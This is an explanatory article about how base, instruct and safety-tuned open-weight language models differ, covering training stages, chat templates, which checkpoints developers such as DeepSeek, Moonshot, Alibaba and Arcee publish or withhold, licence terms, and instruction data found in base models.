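# Base, instruct and safety-tuned releases of open-weight language models

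## What are base, instruct and safety-tuned models?

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. To generate text, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model. Training happens in stages, and the weights at any given point are called a checkpoint. Some developers keep every checkpoint on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, which means anyone can download one or more of the checkpoints.

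A base checkpoint comes from the end of pretraining, before the developer's main effort to shape the model's behaviour, and it continues whatever text it receives. An instruct checkpoint has had further training on requests and replies, so it answers requests. Reasoning or "thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps before the answer, are also instruct checkpoints. A safety-tuned release is a published checkpoint that someone has trained to refuse or redirect some requests. The same file is often both instruct and safety-tuned.

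A release is open-weight if its parameters can be downloaded. To be open-source, it must also include the code and the information about training data that others would use to study and rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source definition, asks for.

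### The training stages

Most developers describe their training only in part, so the best view of the whole sequence comes from the few who publish every step. Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model from the chip maker AMD, is one such case. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, give the data for each stage, and AMD released a checkpoint after each:

| Stage | Data | Amount | Checkpoint name |
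|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens | Pretrain |
| Mid-training | Selected web, code, maths, science, instruction and reasoning text | About 100 billion tokens in each of three variants | Midtrain |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then more maths and code | About 214 billion tokens | Base |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with worked answers | About 2.9 million examples | SFT |
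| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs | DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with instructions that a program can check | 29,800 prompts | Think |

Pretraining takes most of the computing power. At each position in a document, the model assigns some probability p to the token that comes next, and training adjusts the weights to minimize −log p, averaged over the corpus. This quantity is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and estimates that laboratories gather 10 to 20 times as much as they use. Some of the text is synthetic. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six fully open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi,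 the developers generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. Developers switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen selection, usually while lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers commonly introduce high-quality data when that rate is falling fastest. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes extending the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, in the same stage. The largest K2-Horizon model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, while its context window grew from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The data included instruction-following data and records of software agents at work, already formatted as chats.

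These late stages can sharply raise or lower a model's abilities. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, Instella-MoE scored 70.9 after pretraining and 77.1 after mid-training, fell to 62.8 when AMD trained it on long documents, and rose to 81.5 after another round of training on maths and code. AMD called the result "Base" only after that round, so a base checkpoint may already have been trained on many questions with answers.

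Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of post-training. The model trains on prompts paired with the kind of answers the developer wants. The objective is still to minimise −log p, but now summed only over the answer's tokens, given the prompt. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly elicits and formats abilities the model already has. Even so, the datasets have grown. Lambert gives roughly 10,000 instruction examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3, from the research institute Ai2, in 2024.

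Some qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, and preference training is meant for those. An annotator, human or machine, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Lambert's example asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue: one answer explains Rayleigh scattering, the other trails off into "and stuff". In the classic method the developer uses many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores are fitted so that the probability of answer A beating answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training adjusts it to maximise

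average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, a model tends to find text that scores well but reads badly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) made RLHF widely known by reporting that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had only been pretrained.

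Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. For Instella-MoE, AMD took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, so Instella-MoE learned from the difference in quality between them.

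Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses checks, such as whether a program passes its test or a proof holds, instead of annotators' preferences. The model attempts each task several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Instella-MoE produced eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step, for 1,400 steps. The K2-Horizon developers trained five separate copies of their largest model this way, for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model and did more supervised fine-tuning.

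The order in the table is common but not universal. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, for Ai2's OLMo 2. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage. One branch of OLMo 3 went from the base checkpoint to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

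### One prompt, two checkpoints

Lambert gives two models the same prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the name George W. Bush and then continues with other office-holders, such as Jeb Bush as governor of Florida and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. This is a good continuation, since many documents list office-holders and nothing in particular makes the base model stop. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 trained from the same base weights, replies in a full sentence that Bush was president, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models had the fact, but post-training changed how the model responded to the prompt.

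A base model can also write like a chatbot. *Base Model vs. Instruction-Tuned Model*, a course notebook, compares how two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer a question about what to do on a trip to Paris. The instruct version suggests the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Montmartre. The base version's output starts with a request for more details and a new question about Paris, then gives an apology that "as an AI language model" it knows nothing of the trip, and then begins a numbered list of tips. The notebook shows only one random sample from each model, and the instruct version also had a message about helping travellers, so the comparison is only an illustration. Still, it is a reason not to judge whether a model is base or instruct by the style of one answer.

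### The chat template

An instruct checkpoint still only continues a sequence of tokens. This is the central point about chat models in *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The continuation becomes a conversation because of how the text is laid out. A chat template is the rule that converts a list of messages into one string, with special tokens to mark who is speaking.

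For the Paris question, the string begins with a marker that opens the system turn, the sentence "You help travelers make plans for their trips", and a marker that closes the turn. The user's and assistant's earlier greetings follow, enclosed in markers in the same way, and then the question. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is a reply, because the developer trained the model on many strings in this format. If the user leaves off the final marker, the model may continue the user's message.

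Models built from the same base model can use different chat templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both based on Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B labels every turn with the speaker's role. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse, so anyone who tests a downloaded model for refusals first needs to apply the correct template.

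The system turn holds standing instructions for how the model should behave, and a template can fill it in when the user doesn't. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that Dream-7B's tokenizer inserts the message "You are a helpful assistant" by default in both the base and instruct versions. That message is harmless, but a developer could insert a less neutral one in the same way.

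### Three things called "safety-tuned"

"Safety-tuned" most often describes an instruct model that its own developer trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company trained to decline a wide range of content, to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), and to rank instructions by their source. A model's name is an unreliable guide to whether it has had safety training. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, reserve "chat model" for an instruct model with added safety training, but they acknowledge that developers use "chat" and "instruct" interchangeably and advise checking each model individually.

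People also call a derivative model "safety-tuned" if somebody made it by downloading published weights, training them further on refusals or safer answers, and publishing the result under a new name. The method is the same, but someone other than the original developer chooses what the model should refuse. An organisation might do this because the original model refuses too little for its purposes.

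A safety classifier is a separate model from the one that converses with the user. It reads a prompt or a finished answer and labels it, for example as "unsafe", and the surrounding software then acts on that label. An operator can add or remove a classifier without changing the conversational model's weights, whereas refusal training changes those weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that people who confuse classifiers with refusal training imagine a neutral model under a detachable layer of politeness, and so underestimate what it takes to undo the training.

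### What a download contains

Most of a download is the weights, which take up 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b and 758 GB for the largest K2-Horizon model. The download also includes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from the model's vocabulary (201,088 tokens for gpt-oss), and, for an instruct checkpoint, the chat template. A licence sets the terms of use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and added a usage policy. Developers normally also provide a model card, which describes the model, its training and its test results in as much detail as they choose.

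Downloaded weights don't include the system prompt that a company usually adds when people use the model through its app, or the filters it may run on inputs and outputs. OpenAI warns that businesses running gpt-oss may have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It calls its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many different parties will build and maintain the systems that use the models. OpenAI also notes that once the weights are released, it cannot recall them or stop a determined person from training the refusals away.

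### Four places where an answer can be restricted

A developer can filter harmful material out of the pretraining data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, focusing on hazardous biological knowledge and reusing filters it had built for an earlier model. If the filtering works, the model can provide little information on the subject in any format, and it will probably give a vague or mistaken answer rather than refuse.

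Refusals in the strict sense come from post-training. The weights may still contain the knowledge, but the developer has made the model likely to decline or to reply with approved wording.

The template or system prompt can include a plain-language restriction, such as an instruction to avoid a topic. Any default instruction in the template comes with the download, so the user can read and delete it. The download does not include a system prompt that a host adds.

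The host filter works outside the model. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. In the official app, software on the company's servers monitors prompts and answers and interrupts or overwrites replies on politically sensitive subjects. Running the weights on one's own computer avoids these filters, but according to Lin, this removes only part of the restriction because post-training put the rest into the weights.

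In a chat window, the effects of the host's filter and system prompt, the template's defaults, pretraining data and post-training can look alike. Running the weights on one's own machine rules out the host's filter and system prompt, and editing the template rules out its defaults. Separating the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training is harder. The obvious method is to ask the base and instruct checkpoints the same questions, but this works only if the developer has published both and the base checkpoint has not already picked up instruct-model behavior.

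## Which checkpoints do developers publish, and which do they withhold?

Nearly every developer of open-weight models publishes an instruct checkpoint, but developers publish base checkpoints much less consistently. A company may release a base checkpoint for one model but not the next, or for the small sizes of a family but not the large ones. All nine well-known releases in this table include an instruct checkpoint, but only Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 include a base checkpoint for every size.

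| Developer | Model | Weights published | Base checkpoint | Instruct checkpoint | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-3 | April 2024 | No | Yes | MIT |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | January 2025 | No | Yes | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | Six of eight sizes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Modified MIT |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (two sizes) | August 2025 | No | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
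| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 (two sizes) | April 2026 | Yes, both sizes | Yes | MIT |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | July 2026 | None listed | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None listed | Yes | Kimi K3 License |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | None listed | Yes | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |

"None listed" means that the model card, or a detailed account of the release, names only post-trained checkpoints. It is a weaker claim than "No" because the developer might still publish a base checkpoint later.

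The table covers prominent models, not a random sample, so it can't show how common base releases are among open-weight models in general. It does include some of the companies whose choices affect the most people. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked downloads and derivatives of about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead. What Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish therefore determines what many other people can build on.

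### Full pairs, single checkpoints and cases in between

DeepSeek publishes base and instruct checkpoints for two V4 models, V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (13 billion in Flash and 49 billion in Pro). DeepSeek pretrained them on more than 32 trillion tokens. For the instruct versions, it then trained specialist models in different subjects, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and combined their skills by training one model on their outputs, a method called distillation.

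Even this pair differs in number format as well as training stage, though the format probably matters far less when comparing them. DeepSeek stores most of the base in an 8-bit format but uses a 4-bit format for the instruct checkpoint's "expert" parameters, which make up much of it. DeepSeek also supplied Python scripts in place of the usual chat template.

Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and published base models for all but the two largest, the 32B and the 235B. It has continued to release models quickly. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates Qwen3-Coder-Next to 3 February 2026 and Qwen 3.5 to 15 February. After Qwen3, users can't tell from the family name alone whether a base model exists and have to look for the exact model and size.

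Moonshot, another Chinese company, changed course within about a year. In July 2025 it published Kimi K2 as a base and an instruct checkpoint. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card, the company made that January 2026 model by continuing to pretrain K2's base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card, for a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, covers only one checkpoint. It is an instruct checkpoint, since its thinking mode is always on and users can only choose between low, high and maximum effort.

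Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists four checkpoints from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and none is a base model in the sense of one that has only been pretrained. The four are Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, each in a 16-bit and a 4-bit format. Inkling takes chat messages and a reasoning-effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", which a model gets from post-training. It is easy to mistake for a pretrained-only model because the company offers it as a starting point for others to customise, which is the everyday sense of "base".

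The French company Mistral also released one model in two formats. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main weights, with about a trillion parameters, and a compressed version for Nvidia's newer chips. Both are instruct checkpoints, since users can set the reasoning effort to one of three levels. Mistral has promised a full technical report, which may give more detail about the earlier stages of training.

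Other developers publish more than two checkpoints of a model, as AMD did with Instella-MoE. Ai2, with Olmo 3, and the American company Arcee AI, with Trinity Large, have also published more than one checkpoint from before post-training.

### How the openness index treats base weights

The European Open Source AI Index, the project behind Blankvoort and Dingemanse's guide to model names, tries to record these differences. It marks each model as open, partly open or closed on fourteen parameters. Some cover documentation, such as a model card or peer-reviewed paper, and others cover access, such as the licence. The index has separate parameters for "Base Model Weights" and "End User Model Weights", and for the training data behind each. In principle, a developer who publishes only an instruct checkpoint should get credit for the end-user weights but not the base weights.

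OpenAI published no base model for gpt-oss-120b. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry nevertheless has the same note under "Base Model Weights" as under "End User Model Weights", that the weights are available under Apache 2.0, and both link to the gpt-oss-120b folder. A reader who looked only at the "Base Model Weights" line would conclude that OpenAI had released a base.

The likely cause is the index's rule that editors copy the end-user entry into the base entry where the distinction between the two models is "not applicable". The rule makes sense for a model with only one stage of training, but it fits gpt-oss badly, because OpenAI pretrained the model, then post-trained it, and withheld the earlier checkpoint. The rest of the entry is more informative. The editors found no peer-reviewed paper, and they note that the Apache licence covers only the weights. Readers using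 the index to find base models can check whether the two weights entries link to different files, as they would for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose base has its own download.

### Hosted first, weights later

Some developers also withhold the instruct weights for days or weeks, selling access to the model on their own servers before they put the files online.

| Model | Hosted access began | Weights published | Gap |
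|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

Moonshot gave a technical explanation for the delay with K3 in its launch post, also titled *Kimi K3*, saying it was working with inference partners (companies that run models for customers) and open-source maintainers to make the rollout reliable. This is plausible, since K3's architecture was new and other people's software had to support it. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day the weights came out, seven providers were already selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

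The delay also made Moonshot the only seller of K3 for eleven days, which the company had probably considered. But it could not take full advantage of this. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other hosts could serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

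The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists what Moonshot published alongside the K3 weights, including a technical report, high-performance code for the model's attention layers, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale. Moonshot did not publish a base model.

Moonshot followed the same schedule with K3.1 Pro. When the model reached Moonshot's paid service, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quoted a promise of full weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka) gives 4 November as the release date, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported the release the next morning.

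Mistral gave Large 4 more reinforcement learning in the three weeks between opening the hosted preview and publishing the weights. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral also replaced the option to turn reasoning off with a "low" setting. The published model therefore differs from the one customers were using in early October, and results from testing the preview's refusals might not hold for the published weights.

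The hosted model and the published weights can differ again after release. Cornelißen reports that Mistral has observed since the preview that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and that the company plans to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. People who run the weights themselves will get those changes only if they download a new version.

### Licences that bind large commercial users

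The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the legal notices. These terms cover DeepSeek V4, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and the Phi models. Moonshot and Mistral added conditions to MIT's permissions, aimed at big companies or companies that rent out models.

Moonshot AI added one paragraph to the license for the K2 series. It requires companies to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Few products are that large, and the requirement is easy to meet.

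In the K3 licence, Moonshot AI kept the display rule and added one for "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning those that let outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

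A cloud company with $30 million in yearly revenue would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 through an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model. It would need one even if K3 brought in very little, because Moonshot counts the revenue of the whole group. It would not need one if it ran K3 only for its own staff and gave outsiders neither the model nor its outputs. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is over it.

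Mistral has no revenue threshold. Cornelißen explains that even a small company with a Model as a Service business needs its own licence for any commercial use of Large 4. Other companies get easier terms from Mistral than from Moonshot, because Mistral doesn't ask for its name on the product. Neither developer defines when a customer has "meaningful control over the inputs", so a company whose product lets customers write almost any prompt can't be sure whether it counts as a Model as a Service business.

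Moonshot's conditions also cover derivative works, so a large host still needs an agreement to offer a version of K3 that a volunteer has retrained and published under a new name. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". The terms differ because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out restrictions on particular kinds of business.

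A permissive licence does not mean that the developer has published the base model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under one of the most permissive licences in common use but withheld the base model, while Moonshot published K2's base model under its own licence terms.

### Why a developer might keep the base

Developers almost never explain why they publish some checkpoints and withhold others. One of the few public exchanges about it is *Base model*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page of a Phi-3 model. In it, mrfakename asked whether Microsoft would release the base model or whether there wasn't one. A Microsoft employee replied that, as far as they knew, base models were "not expected to be released", at least in the coming weeks, and closed the discussion. Nobody from Microsoft answered a follow-up question about the reason.

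What follows is therefore inference from how companies have behaved, and the behaviour does not all point the same way.

Safety is the most obvious possible reason to withhold a base model, which largely lacks refusal training. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, averaged over three sets of test prompts, and it could not expect a similar rate from the base model it started with. Publishing the base would save an attacker from having to train the refusals out. But if attackers can remove the refusals anyway, withholding the base makes misuse harder without preventing it, and how much that matters depends on how easy the refusals are to remove. DeepSeek evidently did not think the risk was decisive, since it published a base with 1.6 trillion parameters.

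Concern about competition fits the pattern at Alibaba and Moonshot better. A rival would most want a strong base, because it could then skip pretraining, the most expensive stage. Moonshot built K2.5 on K2's base, but stopped publishing a base with K3, the same release in which it tightened the licence against competing hosts. Alibaba's choice with Qwen3 looks similar, since it withheld the two bases that had cost the most to train. This isn't proof, because Moonshot also allows people to fine-tune K3 and publish the results, which would be strange if its main worry were rivals building on its work. DeepSeek competes in the same market and publishes its bases under the MIT licence.

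Developers may also withhold a base model to avoid the work of supporting another set of files, which is considerable for the largest models. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, and it would be larger if Moonshot hadn't trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, starting at supervised fine-tuning. A base from before that stage would probably need a bulkier format. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 5.6 terabytes at 16. Few people could run it, and some of those who tried would complain that it didn't answer their questions. But the extra work can't be the reason in every case. Qwen3-32B is much smaller, and Alibaba was already supporting bases for six other sizes. The Phi-3 models are small as well.

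Some developers may also have no checkpoint they would be willing to call a base, because they added instruction data early in training. That was the other half of mrfakename's question, and Microsoft's employee did not answer it directly.

### What users lose without a base

In the same Phi-3 discussion, another user asked for the base model to adapt it to a new language. The usual method is to continue pretraining on a large amount of text in that language and then teach the model to follow instructions in it. A user can start from an instruct checkpoint instead, but training on plain text tends to weaken the chat behaviour that the developer trained in, and the problem gets worse as the amount of text grows. The user then has to restore that behaviour, normally without the developer's post-training data.

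Another commenter said more bluntly that, without a base model, users had to either accept an instruct model the commenter considered "terrible" or train a different one on top of it. Ai2 did not face this choice with Tülu 3 405B because Meta had published the base model. Developers who start from an instruct checkpoint inherit its tone, refusals and chat format. They may be able to train over these traits, but it is hard to be sure that none remain.

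Many projects don't need a pretrained checkpoint. A company that wants a model to handle its own documents will usually want to keep the developer's training in following instructions. Hugging Face's staff had no pretrained checkpoint of Inkling and didn't need one to train the model further with ECHO, a method in which the model learns to predict what its software environment will return while also learning which actions succeed. The lack of a pretrained checkpoint matters most to people who want to decide for themselves what the model should refuse and how it should talk.

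When a developer withholds a base model, other researchers cannot compare their own models with it. Moonshot AI tested K2's base against other pretrained models but could not include the base of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model because Alibaba had not released it, according to a note in the *Kimi K2 Base* card. Moonshot instead used Qwen2.5-72B, an older and much smaller model. K2's base scored 70.2 on the MATH test and Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.0, but this result doesn't show how K2's base would have compared with that of the largest Qwen3 model.

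DeepSeek's published scores for V4-Pro give an idea of what a comparison between a model's own base and instruct checkpoints can turn up:

| Test | Base | Instruct, thinking off | Instruct, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 73.5 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 55.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |

The instruct checkpoint does better on the multiple-choice exam in both modes. But on short factual questions it scores ten points below the base when it answers without thinking, and V4-Flash shows a smaller drop of the same kind. Post-training may have made the model worse at recalling facts quickly, or some or all of the gap may come from the test, because DeepSeek gave the base 25 example questions with answers before each factual question and scored the two checkpoints by different measures. Outsiders can check by downloading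 both V4 checkpoints and running them under the same conditions, but only OpenAI can make this comparison for gpt-oss.

The same limit applies to refusals. A researcher can show that gpt-oss or Kimi K3 declines a question, but can't put that question to the model as it was before post-training. With Qwen3, the researcher can make this comparison at 14 billion parameters but not at 32 billion, and so has to assume that post-training changed the larger model in much the same way as the smaller one.

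## Is a published base model free of tuning?

A published base model is usually not entirely free of tuning. Its developer may have trained it on a great many questions and instructions with answers before saving the base checkpoint, as with Instella-MoE. This makes any comparison with the instruct version less clear.

Developers and researchers disagree about where mid-training belongs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, treats it as a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes it in building the base model.

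### One training run, three checkpoints

In January 2026 Arcee AI published three checkpoints from one training run of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. In its launch post, *Trinity Large*, Arcee claims that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. Arcee gives no count to support this and had an interest in setting its own product apart, but the claim fits the other models described below.

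Arcee saved the earliest checkpoint, TrueBase, after 10 trillion tokens of training, while the learning rate was still at its full value. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists the checkpoint's instruction data as "None".

Arcee made Base by training TrueBase on another 7 trillion tokens. It shifted the data mix from general web pages towards code, maths and science, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. It then extended the context window from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

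Trinity Large Preview is Trinity Large Base with light post-training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data, human-written prompts, instructions generated by stronger models and records of coding agents at work, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning. Arcee had used most of its cluster time for pretraining, and it calls Preview a preliminary release.

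| Test | TrueBase | Base | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 51.6 | 66.0 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 48.2 | 65.2 | Not given |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 81.5 | 80.8 | Not given |

Arcee tested Preview with a separate suite for instruct models, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the other two. Between TrueBase and Base, the score rose by 17 points on MATH500 and hardly moved on WinoGrande, which fits the shift towards maths and code. But Arcee changed the data, lowered the learning rate and added 70% more training all at once, so it is unclear from the scores how much each change contributed to the gain.

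The label on Base is doubtful. Its card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, also lists the instruction data as "None". Yet Sirovatka and colleagues report that the 117 billion tokens Arcee used to extend the context window included instruction-style data, some of it from FLAN, a large public collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Arcee added this data to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Base has been through context extension, so the card is wrong unless "instruction data" means only a separate round of instruction tuning. The entry may be a copying error, since the card also lists "no extended-context tuning" among the model's limitations, in the same words as the TrueBase card, although elsewhere it gives Base a window of 512,000 tokens.

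Even TrueBase's training data probably includes many questions with answers. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, and one of its methods was to turn a page into question-and-answer pairs. Arcee doesn't report how much of this text was used in each training phase. But synthetic text of all kinds makes up about 40% of the full data mix, so TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens very likely include some of these pairs.

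Arcee AI's labels also vary between its models. *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, like TrueBase, is a checkpoint from before Arcee lowered the learning rate (called "annealing"). But Arcee saved the Mini checkpoint after 8.8 trillion tokens, which covers the first two of that model's three data phases, while TrueBase had not gone beyond its first phase.

### Instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training

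Ai2 published the data for Olmo 3 along with the weights, so nobody has to rely on the model card. It pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained it on 100 billion, and then trained it on long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B). The result of all three stages is called Olmo 3 Base. Grouped by type, the mid-training mix looks like this:

| Type of data | Tokens (billions) |
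|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Synthetic maths | 19.2 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Thinking traces | 8.3 |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1 |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 |

More than a quarter of the mix is therefore questions with answers, instructions or worked reasoning, not counting the maths. Ettinger and colleagues say the purpose was to lay the groundwork for post-training, and they judged candidate mixes partly by fine-tuning the resulting models and testing those. Some of the thinking traces Olmo 3 Base was trained on come from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, both post-trained reasoning models.

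The instruction data makes up only about 0.1% of the model's training data, but it includes 1.45 million examples that Ai2 had prepared for fine-tuning Tülu 3, more than the roughly one million Ai2 used to fine-tune that model. These examples also come late in training, when fairly small amounts of data had large effects on Instella-MoE's scores.

Ai2 left the chat markers out of the Tülu 3 conversations and joined the messages with blank lines. This makes less difference than one might expect. When a model trains on a question q followed by its answer a, the loss is

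−log p(q, a) = −log p(q) − log p(a | q).

The second term is the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises, so the model gets the same kind of training in answering questions, along with training in writing them. Learning to associate answering with the markers of a chat template is left for post-training.

Other base models have also been trained on instruction data. OLMo 2's mid-training mix already included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, according to *OLMo-Detect*. Liu and colleagues report that AMD built all three mid-training variants of Instella-MoE on the Olmo 3 mix, so Ai2's instruction data also went into another developer's base model.

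Researchers can work around the problem, at least with Olmo 3. Ai2 released its intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can start a comparison from one saved before mid-training. They can also search the mid-training data for refusals that the base model could have learned from.

### Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium part-funded by the European Union, released Prelude 9B, a base model with nine billion parameters, on 2 December 2026. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. The announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes the model as having no instruction tuning, safety filtering or refusal behaviour. An instruct version is due within weeks.

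The OpenEuroLLM consortium published one checkpoint from before it lowered the learning rate and one from after, as well as intermediate checkpoints. According to an earlier model card, it saved the model every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate over the last 20% of training. Researchers can therefore compare checkpoints to see roughly when a behaviour appeared.

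But OpenEuroLLM has so far published only the data for the first 8 trillion tokens. It is still preparing the data for the last 2 trillion, and other developers have tended to add instructions in that part of a training run. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) points out that researchers can compare the saved checkpoints now but can't reconstruct the whole run. Until the rest of the data is out, Olmo 3 is the better model for tracing a base model's behaviour to its source. Prelude may turn out to be the cleaner base, since the consortium says it did no instruction tuning, but that doesn't rule out instructions in the final data.

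### Do base models already answer like assistants?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with no chat template and no examples. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each output tried to answer the question or merely continued the text, regardless of whether the answer was right.

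The three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often of the six, and the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. The style of the questions can't explain the differences between the models, because all six received the same questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Llama model answered more often when the researchers put the question inside a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

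The researchers also scored two of the Qwen models on five maths benchmarks, changing only the layout of the prompt:

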